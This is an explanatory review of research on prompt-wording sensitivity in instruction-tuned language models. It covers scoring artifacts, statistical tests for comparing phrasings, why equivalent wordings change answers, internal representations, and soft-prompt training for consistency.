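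If a reference answer in NarrativeQA is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", the two share one word out of two, so the overlap score is 0.5. Exact matching would score the answer 0. A model that writes the number in digits under one phrasing of the instruction and in words under another therefore appears to get worse, even though both answers are equally correct.

The largest reported difference is for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rank scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, which is impossible, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5. The figure was probably meant to be 1.7.)

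Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 25% suggests that the scoring went wrong on some templates. Four of the 12 templates number the options 1 to 4 instead of lettering them. If the program looked for letters on those templates too, Gemma-2 would score about 25% on them and perhaps 90% on the other eight, for a standard deviation of about 31 points. That is close to the reported 28, but Hua and colleagues don't specify which labels the program compared. They do report that switching from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of the four open models on this benchmark.

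The table uses Spearman's correlation to show how consistent the models' rankings were across the 12 templates. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional scoring | Ranking agreement, judged by meaning | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
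| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The multiple-choice rows compare only the four open models, because the commercial ones have no rank scores. With all seven models, the judged figure for GPQA Diamond rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Adding three clearly stronger models makes any ranking more stable, so 0.50 is the fair figure to compare with 0.15. NarrativeQA also has only four models, because the stories were too long for some of the others.

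On MATH, there is no gap between the conventional scorer and the judge, and Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that a well-designed conventional scorer works as well as a judge. MATH is also a weak test of rewording, because its templates mostly swap headings like "Problem" and "Task", and some are identical. The only other difference between prompts is the set of solved examples they include.

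The artifact also appears in older models. When the judge scored the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. So the small variation in judged scores doesn't mean that newer models have solved a problem that older ones had.

But the students' marks don't support the conclusion that wording has minimal impact on correctness. Over the six benchmarks, 27% of questions received different marks under different templates, and on GPQA Diamond 48% did. The students judged meaning, so strict matching can't be the cause. The clearest case is again Gemma-2, whose judged accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point even though 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong. As in the tests of newer models, most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

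A judge can also add variation. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results were almost the same for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Judging by meaning also isn't right for every use. If software accepts only a single letter, a correct answer written as a sentence still fails.

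### Rank scoring can exaggerate sensitivity or hide it

Sadrieh makes nearly the opposite complaint about rank scoring, that it can make a model look more robust than it is, because the right option can still rank above the other listed options even when what the model would write changes a great deal.

For example, in one item from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, a couple gets engaged and the model must choose the more likely result, "They planned a wedding" or "They took some time apart". Suppose one phrasing of the instruction gives these answers probabilities of 60% and 30%, and another gives them 6% and 3% because the model is now more likely to begin with a remark about engagements. Rank scoring selects the wedding both times, but a person reading the output would see a correct answer the first time and something else the second.

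Rank scoring can miss changes in the written answers, but it can also show changes that aren't in them. This can happen when a template asks for a full sentence. One template in *Flaw or Artifact?* tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I" and gives the letter several words later. Rank scoring compares the probabilities of the letters immediately after the prompt, where the model would hardly ever write one. Those probabilities are tiny and may have little to do with the model's eventual answer.

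Sadrieh scored the same models on the same 11 test datasets both ways. The table shows averages over each model's ten training runs. The gap is the difference between the best and worst template on each dataset, averaged over datasets. The local variance covers only solvable examples.

| Model | Gap, written answers | Gap, rank scoring | Local variance, written answers | Local variance, rank scoring |
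| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 points | 17.1 points | 0.111 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 points | 20.4 points | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 points | 9.9 points | 0.115 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6 points | 7.0 points | 0.033 | 0.058 |

The best and worst templates score closer together under rank scoring, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. But for three of the four models, results on individual examples vary more. The thesis's argument therefore holds for differences between templates but mostly fails for differences within examples, which are its main concern.

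Part of the difference in local variance comes from the thesis scoring written answers with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, "They took some time apart" scores 0.22 against "They planned a wedding" only because both begin with "They". The score therefore changes by less than a full point when an answer goes from right to wrong. This could shrink the variance somewhat, but not by the factor of almost five seen for Llama 3.1 8B.

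Sadrieh attributes the convergence for Qwen3 8B to a ceiling effect, where the model does so well under rank scoring that the templates have little room to differ. But its rank accuracy is only about 50%. Random guessing would get about 42%, because six of the datasets have two options, four have three and one has four. The templates may have converged because the model did almost equally badly with all of them, perhaps by preferring the same option whatever the wording.

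The written answers did sometimes change in substance. Sadrieh inspected the six COPA examples on which one version of Llama 3.2 1B varied most. The model always wrote one of the two listed answers, so formatting failures can't explain the variation. In the example about the engaged couple, it chose the wedding under three templates and time apart under four. Because these six examples were selected for varying most, they show that real changes happen but not how often.

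### Does the rewording ask for the same thing?

Some of the gap for written answers arises because templates require different answer wording, such as a letter in one and the full text of the option in another. The instruction is still valid, but the model has to get both the answer and its wording right. Only 76 of the 111 templates that Sadrieh used for testing share the most common answer wording for their dataset.

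Restricting the comparison to those 76 templates reduces the gap between the best and worst templates from 28.7 points to 14.0 for Llama 3.2 1B, from 21.7 to 8.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.5 to 11.8 for Qwen3 0.6B, and from 29.6 to 13.6 for Qwen3 8B. Using fewer templates would shrink the gap anyway, but only by about a tenth if their accuracies were normally distributed. So perhaps 40% to 60% of the apparent effect of phrasing in these experiments is associated with a change in the form of the answer. The templates in the largest group may also be more alike in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the effect of those similarities from the effect of answer form.

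Other rewordings drop a constraint or add a false one. The first NarrativeQA template in *Flaw or Artifact?* asks for a single phrase if possible and forbids any explanation, while another only asks for a short answer. A third introduces the text as a mystery or thriller, and a fourth as a fragment of the "Galactic Chronicles", regardless of what the story is about. One multiple-choice template asks for the answer the model prefers, which isn't quite the same as the correct one. A careful editor would have rejected several of the templates that Hua and colleagues call paraphrases. These faults should make the models look more sensitive, so they don't undermine the finding that judged accuracy was stable.

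Human-written templates also need checking. Sadrieh checked 530 PromptSource templates against the three filters described earlier (the template must fit the current dataset, keep the type of task, and be answerable). By the thesis's own counts, 115 of them (22%) failed.

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 training datasets | 405 | 304 | 25% |
| 11 test datasets | 125 | 111 | 11% |
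| HellaSwag (test) | 11 | 5 | 55% |
| COPA (test) | 12 | 7 | 42% |
| TREC (training) | 18 | 5 | 72% |

This shows that an evaluator who uses the whole collection unfiltered will count many unsuitable prompts as evidence of sensitivity. It doesn't measure how often people paraphrase incorrectly, though. Some templates failed only because the dataset had changed since volunteers wrote them, and PromptSource deliberately includes templates that turn a dataset into a different task.

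Rejection rates for machine-made paraphrases depend heavily on which model writes them and how they are checked. In the studies described in the previous section, the judges rejected 8% of the rewrites by Gemini 3.8 Flash, while 35% of those by an untrained Qwen2.5-3B failed the meaning check. Other models made these decisions, so neither figure is a true error rate. The 8% also includes rewrites that were unnatural or too close to the original. But even if only a tenth of the paraphrases are invalid, a set of 20 will contain about two, and these can easily determine the worst-case score.

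### Telling a difference from chance

A model that answers 60% of all possible questions correctly won't get exactly 60 out of 100 right in every test. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

Evaluators normally test every phrasing on the same questions. An unusually hard set then lowers the scores for all phrasings, and only the questions that the model gets right under one phrasing and wrong under another help show which is better. If an evaluator instead tested two phrasings on different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points, and a gap of 6 points would be weak evidence that one phrasing is better.

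Only the questions with different results matter. Let b be the number that the model gets right only under phrasing A, and c the number it gets right only under phrasing B. With n questions,

difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table shows two ways to get a difference of 6 points on 100 questions. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed question were equally likely to favour either phrasing.

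| Right only under A | Right only under B | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 6 points | 3.1 points | 0.11 |
| 23 | 17 | 6 points | 6.3 points | 0.43 |

The evidence for a real difference between the two phrasings is stronger in the first row, though still weak. Readers can't distinguish the rows using the two accuracies alone, so if a study publishes only accuracies, they can't run the right test. In the second row, the model is also highly sensitive to wording, even though neither phrasing is clearly better.

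Comparing the best phrasing with the worst needs more caution, because the evaluator picks the pair after seeing the results. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 80 of 100 questions under ten equally good phrasings, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right each time. The best phrasing will still beat the worst by about 7 points on average. Ten phrasings make 45 possible pairs, and an ordinary significance test on the most extreme pair doesn't account for its having been picked from all 45.

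Sadrieh compares training methods with a paired bootstrap, which resamples each dataset with replacement 9,999 times and recalculates the difference between two methods on the same examples each time. A method counts as better only if the difference is above zero at a significance threshold of 0.005, which is stricter than the usual 0.05 because the thesis makes many comparisons. The same procedure would also work for comparing phrasings. It is especially useful here because the datasets range from 56 examples (CB) to 10,003 (HellaSwag) but count equally in the average. With 56 examples, the standard error at 60% accuracy is 6.5 percentage points.

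However, resampling the examples doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of templates. Different volunteers would have written different templates, and testing on more examples doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Do these objections apply to the 2023 evaluation?

The complaint about strict matching doesn't apply to the accuracy results in *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, because the evaluators ranked the listed options. It may apply to the summaries, where word overlap fell but a measure closer to meaning barely changed.

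The problems with rank scoring apply to Sun and colleagues' results, but exact matching gave the same accuracy in most cases. This is reassuring because the two methods can agree only if the models usually wrote one of the listed options. On MMLU, the standard deviation across student phrasings was only 0.8 to 0.9 points for four of the five models, which leaves little room for a large scoring artifact. The variation was about as small on ARC-Challenge when a judge scored the answers.

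Chance is a bigger problem on the small tasks. Known unknowns and code description have only a few dozen questions each, so one question is worth roughly two points. The losses of 4 to 14 points on known unknowns may therefore amount to two to seven questions. Averaging over ten phrasings doesn't fix this, because all ten use the same questions.

The number of phrasings also limits how precise the results are. The table shows estimates of how much each loss could vary with a different group of students. These estimates use the published standard deviations, assume that the phrasings are independent, and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

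| Model and dataset | Loss | Standard error from the choice of phrasings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0++, Winowhy | 38.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Alpaca-7B, VitaminC | 33.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Alpaca-13B, VitaminC | 31.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Alpaca-7B, known unknowns | 14.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Flan-T5-11B, code description | 10.7 points | 7.0 points |

One or two unfortunate phrasings could easily explain the loss on code description, but the losses on Winowhy and VitaminC are far too large to explain that way.

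Alpaca-7B averaged 18.1% on VitaminC with the students' instructions, well below the third that random guessing would get. Chance could plausibly explain a 15-point shortfall only if the test had fewer than about 40 questions, and VitaminC is a large dataset. With a standard deviation of 5.3 points, at least nine of the ten phrasings must have scored below a third, so the low average isn't due to just one or two of them.

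The simplest explanation for such a low score is that the model chose the same verdict for nearly every claim. Its accuracy would then be close to the share of claims for which that verdict is right, and 18% is a plausible share for the rarest of three verdicts. Rank scoring could encourage this, because the model may assign one option a higher probability than the others whatever the claim says, and rank scoring doesn't correct for that.

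The 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 may also have given the same verdict for every claim and every phrasing, which would explain why its low accuracy on VitaminC hardly varied among the students' instructions.

If this is what happened, the change of instruction still had a real effect, since Alpaca-7B did far better with observed phrasings under the same scoring method. But the 33-point loss would mainly measure how strongly the model came to prefer one option, not how much worse it had become at checking facts. Counting how often Alpaca-7B chose each verdict under each phrasing would test this explanation, and having a person grade its written answers would show whether the loss remains without rank scoring.

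## Why does an equivalent phrasing change the answer?

A common explanation is that instruction tuning teaches models to associate particular wordings with particular kinds of answer. In training, a model may process "Pick one category for the following text" thousands of times, always followed by one of the listed categories. An instruction with the same meaning but few of the same words may not produce the same behaviour as reliably. If this is right, familiar wordings should improve performance even when they ask for the wrong thing, and unfamiliar ones should reduce it even when they are correct. Experiments have found some evidence of both effects, but they also show that models respond to what an instruction means. Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of other differences between two wordings.

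### Training that doesn't depend on the instruction

A model can often do a training task without using the instruction. If the input is a film review and the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", the task is obvious. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) measured how much the instruction adds by training T5 models on simplified task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the information about permitted answers, and for tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition. The resulting models did almost as well as models trained on the full definitions. Kung and Peng report that tuning on the simplified definitions could raise the ROUGE-L score from 22 to 46.

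They also compared instruction tuning with random guessing on classification tasks that were absent from training. Guessing scored 42.6% on exact match, a model tuned on a small amount of data scored 43%, and untuned T5 scored 30%. In that setting, nearly all of the gain from tuning could come from learning to reply with one of the permitted answers. This doesn't show that models trained on millions of examples learn nothing more. But if a model can reduce its training error without using the meaning of the instruction, training does little to make it respond the same way to equivalent wordings.

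The style of the training instructions seems to matter too. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) cites two studies of this. In one, models tuned on bare task names did badly with full-sentence instructions. In the other, by Gu and colleagues, accuracy fell when short sentences replaced the paragraph-length definitions used in training. However, the short instructions came with different tasks, so the second result is weaker evidence than the survey implies.

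### Misleading instructions that work

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) kept the task the same and changed what the instruction asked for. Their main task was natural language inference on RTE, where the model answers "yes" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "no" otherwise. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories.

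| Template | What it adds to the premise and hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Instructive | a question about whether the hypothesis follows |
| Moderately misleading | a question about a related task, such as whether one sentence paraphrases the other |
| Extremely misleading | a question about an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
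| Null | nothing |

A model that answered the paraphrase question as worded would do badly at judging entailment. One of the researchers labelled 30 examples by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that said "yes" only to the paraphrase would be right on about 14 of the 30, no better than chance.

Without solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with either kind of misleading template as with the instructive ones, and the 11-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with the moderately misleading ones. T0++ was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly across all the categories. Its broader instruction tuning may have made it more responsive to meaning, although Webson and Pavlick think it still did too well with the bad templates.

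They ran most of their other tests after training each model further on 4 to 256 examples in the same template. After this training, irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones for every model tested. These results are weaker evidence about zero-shot use, because with enough examples a model becomes familiar with even the sentence about bonito flakes.

A model can ignore a change of task and still be affected by a harmless rewording if its answers depend on features of the text other than the instruction's meaning. The familiarity explanation fits T0's results reasonably well. T0's developers had kept all natural language inference tasks and templates out of its training data, so the correct instructions were new to it too. The misleading questions, about things like sentiment and paraphrase, may have been closer to tasks it had been trained on.

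### A wrong instruction from the training data

*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* contains a more direct test of familiarity. Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench tasks:

- **closest**: an observed instruction from the training task most like the test task;
- **wrong**: an observed instruction from a very different training task with a similar input and output format;
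- **students'**: ten correct, unobserved instructions per task, written by graduate students;
- **designer's**: the correct, unobserved instruction supplied by the person who created the task;
- **nonsensical**: an irrelevant sentence, such as a demand from a council of street raccoons;
- **negated**: the closest instruction with a word like "not" inserted.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

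| Task | Closest | Wrong | Students' | Designer's | Nonsensical | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent recognition | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 40.7 | 28.0 |
| Empirical judgments | 39.2 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| Conceptual combinations | 78.0 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 11.2 |
| Language identification | 38.9 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 12.4 | 36.9 |
| Logical sequence | 56.9 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
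| Crash blossom (ambiguous headlines) | 53.6 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 28.6 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 62.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 65.5 |
| Average | 60.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 30.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that wrong but observed instructions outperform correct but unobserved ones. But the wrong instructions lead the students' by only 0.6 points, while the standard deviations across instructions are 2.2 and 1.8. The wrong instructions do better on four tasks and worse on three, and the difference is not statistically significant (paired t-test on the seven differences, p ≈ 0.55).

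Even the count of four is uncertain, because this model scores 31.6% on language identification with the students' instructions in Sun and colleagues' main results, but 28.8% here. With the higher figure, the wrong instructions would win on only three tasks. Their one-point lead over the designers' instructions also depends entirely on conceptual combinations. Without that task, the designers' instructions would lead by 2.4 points.

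A tie is still surprising, because one would expect a correct instruction to do much better. The closest instructions beat the students' by 3.7 points on average and scored higher on six of the seven tasks (p ≈ 0.03). They beat the wrong ones by 3.1 points. For this model, an unfamiliar wording lowered accuracy about as much as a familiar instruction for a different task. Seven tasks are too few to estimate the size of either effect precisely, and the closest instructions may also have been better written than the students'.

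The wrong instructions also contained many clues to the intended task. The example for language identification asks which category four words belong to, then lists the possible categories. If those are languages and the input is a sentence in one of them, a person could probably guess the task. Rank scoring also helps, since it considers only the listed answers. The nonsensical sentence doesn't describe any format, and accuracy on this task fell to 12.4% when it was used, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 languages.

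The results for negated instructions are evidence against the idea that only familiarity matters. Inserting one word leaves an instruction almost entirely familiar, yet average accuracy fell from 60.5% to 30.0%. On five tasks it fell below the result for the nonsensical sentence. A model that followed the negated instruction would be expected to score low, because the usual answer is no longer the right one. The model seems to have responded to the negation on those five tasks, but it did not on the other two. When the instruction asked for a language the sentence was not written in, the model still picked the language it was written in almost as often as before.

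### Wordings that leave more open

Two phrasings can also differ in how precisely they specify the answer. Xie and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in instructions whose answers scored well and varied little across versions. These were mostly technical terms, like "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, like "compare and contrast". The researchers suggest that such words narrow the range of answers a model might give.

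The word counts alone can't show this, because "algorithm" also indicates that the task is about programming, and answers to programming questions may be easier to score consistently. Xie and colleagues therefore had a program add technical terms and directions to prompts. In code generation, the standard deviation of the scores fell by 40.7%. But added requests for bullet points or a step-by-step derivation make a prompt more specific, so this isn't a test of equivalent phrasings. It's evidence that vague prompts contribute to the variation, which could be true even if familiarity plays no role. Their analysis, which they call mechanistic, concerns the words in the prompts rather than what happens inside the model.

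### Distances between phrasings inside the model

A language model represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and transforms them layer by layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Sun and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar phrasings led to different vectors inside the model. They ran the model on each example under each phrasing and took the vector from the second-to-last layer at the point where the model produces the first token of its answer.

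For each unobserved phrasing u, they then found the observed phrasing o with the nearest vector. If h(p) is the vector for phrasing p,

distance(u) = minₒ ‖h(u) − h(o)‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The table shows average distances for two untreated models and how much accuracy they lost on the students' phrasings.

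| Tasks | Flan-T5-11B: distance | Flan-T5-11B: loss | Flan-T5-3B: distance | Flan-T5-3B: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 points | 22.2 | 0.6 points |
| Yes or no | 25.3 | 2.0 points | 30.1 | 5.5 points |
| Multi-class | 26.1 | 2.8 points | 26.0 | 3.5 points |
| Question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 points | 22.4 | 3.0 points |

Within each model, the groups with larger distances also have larger losses. The correlation is about 0.88 for both models, but with only four groups it isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). The models also share a training collection and a set of student phrasings, so they don't count as independent confirmation. For the smaller model, MMLU and question answering have nearly the same distance but very different losses.

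Sun and colleagues also fitted a line to the percentage change in performance against distance. The slope is −0.2, so 10 extra units of distance are associated with a further loss of about 2%. The p-value is 0.08, and they call the relationship relatively weak. In the July 2023 version, they wrote that dissimilar instructions "tend to result in poorer performance". In the version under review at ICLR, they say only that distance and performance are correlated, which is more accurate.

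The correlation doesn't show that distance between the vectors causes the loss, because the change in the answer could instead explain the distance. Each vector comes from just before the model's first output token, so it already contains most of what determines the answer. If one phrasing leads to "B" and another to "C", their vectors will probably differ, whatever made the answers differ. The distance could just be another measure of the changed output.

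Missing information could also cause both the distance between the vectors and the loss in accuracy. The students wrote general instructions for MMLU but task-specific ones for BIG-bench, and a few of the BIG-bench instructions left out information such as the answer options. Bringing the vectors closer together wouldn't restore that information.

A researcher could test for causation by keeping the unobserved phrasing and changing only the model's internal state. This could be done by copying a vector from a run with an observed phrasing into the same early layer of the run with the unobserved one, then checking whether accuracy recovers. Sun and colleagues' proposed soft prompt tests the same idea less directly, because training it can change the answers in ways unrelated to distance.

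### Internal states grouped by format

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They trained small language models to play two text-based games by rewarding successful actions. In one, the model navigates a grid, and in the other, TWC-Medium, it does household chores. Each prompt contains a goal, the possible actions, a scene description and an inventory.

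The researchers presented this information in four formats: plain sections separated by line breaks, the same sections in a different order, sections marked with tags, and ordinary prose. Only the prose version is a rewording in the usual sense. Models trained only on the first format succeeded in over 90% of household episodes in some cases, but their success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points with certain other formats.

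Aissi and colleagues then compared the models' internal vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the table, "same format" compares different game situations in one format, and "same situation" compares one situation in different formats. All the results are for the household game.

| Model | Comparison | Before training | Trained on one format | Trained on all four | Trained on one format, with alignment |
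| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | Same format | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| | Same situation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | Same format | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| | Same situation | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Same format | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | Same situation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Before alignment, the vectors depended far more on the format than on the situation in the game. For the 780-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the same-situation figure is about as large as the figure itself, so some pairs of formats were probably much closer than others.

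Training on all four formats made success rates in the household game much more even, but it left the formats' vectors as far apart as before. This is evidence that distance by itself doesn't cause a loss of accuracy. Accuracy may depend instead on whether the rest of the model has learned to produce the right action from each format's vectors. Training on only one format doesn't teach the model to do this for the others.

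The last column shows models that were rewarded on one format only and trained with an added contrastive loss. This loss trains a model to place its vectors for the same situation in different formats closer together than its vectors for different situations. Aissi and colleagues tested these models and the models trained on all four formats on a fifth format that neither group had been given in training. The models with the contrastive loss succeeded in 92%, 86% and 76% of episodes, from smallest to largest, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% for the models trained on all four formats.

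This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the vectors deliberately and performance on a new format improved. But the aligned models also practised the game in one format for all 500,000 steps, while the others divided the same number of steps among four, so some of the advantage may come from having learned the game better. Closer vectors do seem to help with new formats, but they aren't necessary for consistent performance across familiar ones, since the models trained on all four formats achieved it without them.

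### More consistent than the base model, but still sensitive

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) found that instruction tuning mostly made models less sensitive to rephrasing. They compared LLaMA-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, with ten versions of it tuned on different instruction datasets. If tuning only attached behaviour to particular wordings, one might expect it to make models more sensitive.

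| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 31.1% | 33.6–45.3% |
| Gap between best and worst of three MMLU instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2–1.1 points |
| Same answer to paraphrased factual statements (ParaRel) | 81.9% | 80.5–84.8% |
| Consistency on paraphrased classification inputs, after further training (BECEL) | 84.7% | 84.8–89.4% |

All ten tuned models had a smaller gap on MMLU. The ParaRel results were less clear. Six models improved by more than 1.4 points, the difference that Fierro and colleagues treat as meaningful. The tuned models' vectors also separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences better in 28 of 30 comparisons. One of the other two showed no change, and in the other, a model tuned on ShareGPT conversations did worse than the base model.

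Fierro and colleagues used different prompts for the base model than for the tuned models, because a model without instruction tuning doesn't reliably follow instructions. Some of the difference in consistency between them could therefore come from the prompts.

These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' because the two studies make different comparisons. Fierro and colleagues compare a tuned model with its base, while Sun and colleagues compare a tuned model's accuracy on observed and unobserved phrasings. For example, tuning could raise accuracy from 30% to 50% on observed phrasings and from 30% to 45% on unobserved ones. The tuned model would then be more accurate than its base on both sets, but still five points less accurate on unobserved phrasings than on observed ones.

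Three instructions are also a mild test of sensitivity to wording. One of the ten tuned versions, trained on the Stanford Alpaca data, scored 0.4 points higher with its best MMLU instruction than with its worst. For Alpaca-7B, which was tuned on the same data, Sun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the students' 20 instructions. If accuracies were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best and worst of three random instructions would differ by about 3.7 points on average. The students' wordings evidently varied in ways that the three instructions didn't.

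Fierro and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find out why their factual answers had become more consistent. To complete a statement like "X was born in", a model has to retrieve facts about X, represent the relation (being born somewhere), and extract the matching fact. The tuned models' vectors for X contained more words associated with X than the base model's did. Among the tuned models, those whose attention layers extracted the final answer more often were also more consistent, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.92 in the middle layers. But the researchers found no evidence that tuning improved the representation of the relation, the part that the paraphrases reworded.

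The improvement may therefore come from stronger recall and not from treating different wordings more alike. Suppose a rewording can shift the gap in log probability between a model's top two answers by up to 1. If the gap is less than 1 on 40 of 100 questions, rewording can change the answer to any of those 40. If tuning strengthens recall so that only 25 questions have such a small gap, rewording can change only those 25 answers. The model becomes more consistent, even though rewording shifts its probabilities as much as before.

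## How is a soft prompt trained to make answers consistent?

In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun and colleagues put a few trainable vectors in front of the input. They trained these vectors to bring the model's probabilities under a reworded instruction closer to its probabilities under the original, by penalising the difference between the two. They trained one set of vectors for Flan-T5-3B and another for Alpaca-7B, and left both models' weights unchanged.

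### What a soft prompt is

A language model first splits its input into tokens and looks each one up in the embedding layer, a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. An instruction of 50 tokens becomes 50 vectors of d numbers each, and the rest of the model works only on those vectors. The value of d is 2,048 in Flan-T5-3B and 4,096 in Alpaca-7B.

A soft prompt bypasses the table. It consists of n extra vectors of the same length, θ₁ to θₙ, placed before the vectors e(x₁) to e(x_T) of the instruction and input:

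θ₁, …, θₙ, e(x₁), …, e(x_T)

The rest of the model handles the soft prompt's n vectors like n additional tokens. But the trained vectors don't have to match those of any real tokens, so a soft prompt can't be read as text or typed into a chat window. Using one requires access to the inside of the model, which only the developers have for most commercial models.

As in ordinary fine-tuning, a program runs the model, computes a loss (a number that is lower when the predictions are better), and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each number would affect the loss. Soft-prompt training then adjusts only the n × d numbers in the θ vectors and leaves the model's weights, which fine-tuning would adjust, unchanged. The backward calculation still passes through the whole model, so each step takes substantial computation, but there is no second copy of the model to store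 afterwards.

These few vectors can affect every prediction through attention, the part of each layer that lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. In Flan-T5's encoder, which reads the input, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, so the soft prompt's internal vectors also change with the instruction. Alpaca-7B has only a decoder, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Its soft prompt comes first, so the prompt's internal vectors are the same whatever instruction follows.

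People usually train a separate soft prompt for each task. Sun and colleagues instead trained one soft prompt per model on a mixture of tasks. In their main comparison, they used it for MMLU and the 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks, so it had to work for tasks and instructions it wasn't trained on.

### Prompt tuning or prefix tuning?

Prompt tuning (Lester et al., 2021) adds trained vectors only at the input, as described above, while prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) adds them at every layer, as keys and values for attention. Prefix tuning takes many more parameters and gives more direct control over the model. Li and Liang also found training more stable when a small extra network generated the prefix, and they discarded this network after training.

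Sun and colleagues describe a soft prompt with d × n parameters, which they call equivalent to adding n new tokens before the instruction. This is the first method, but in their results they label it "prefix tuning", which is the second. In the July 2023 version, they also write that they followed Li and Liang's setup and trained the prefix "with the MLP layers", meaning the small extra network.

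The table compares the number of trainable parameters in the version under review at ICLR with the number each design would need, which helps to identify the design used.

| Model | 10 vectors at the input | 30 vectors at the input | 10 positions at every layer | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-3B | 20,480 | 61,440 | at least 983,000 | 61,000 |
| Alpaca-7B | 40,960 | 122,880 | 2.6 million | 122,000 |

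Both reported parameter counts fit 30 vectors at the input and are far too small for full prefix tuning. A formula in the appendix also joins the soft prompt to the word vectors before the encoder, as prompt tuning does. So the method was almost certainly prompt tuning, perhaps with an extra network not included in the counts.

The soft prompt's length is less certain. Sun and colleagues give it as 10 vectors, but their parameter counts imply 30. The discrepancy may not matter much, because they tried several lengths and found no significant relationship between length and either accuracy or the distance between the model's internal representations of different phrasings. Even with 30 vectors, the soft prompt has only about one parameter for every 50,000 in the model.

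### Making the paraphrases

Sun and colleagues took the training data from the collections the two models had already been trained on. They drew 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,002 tasks at random, and 986 examples from Flan in the same proportions as the original mixture. They then had GPT-4 reword the instructions. None of the students' instructions were in this data, so the later tests on them are a fair way to check whether the training carries over to new wordings.

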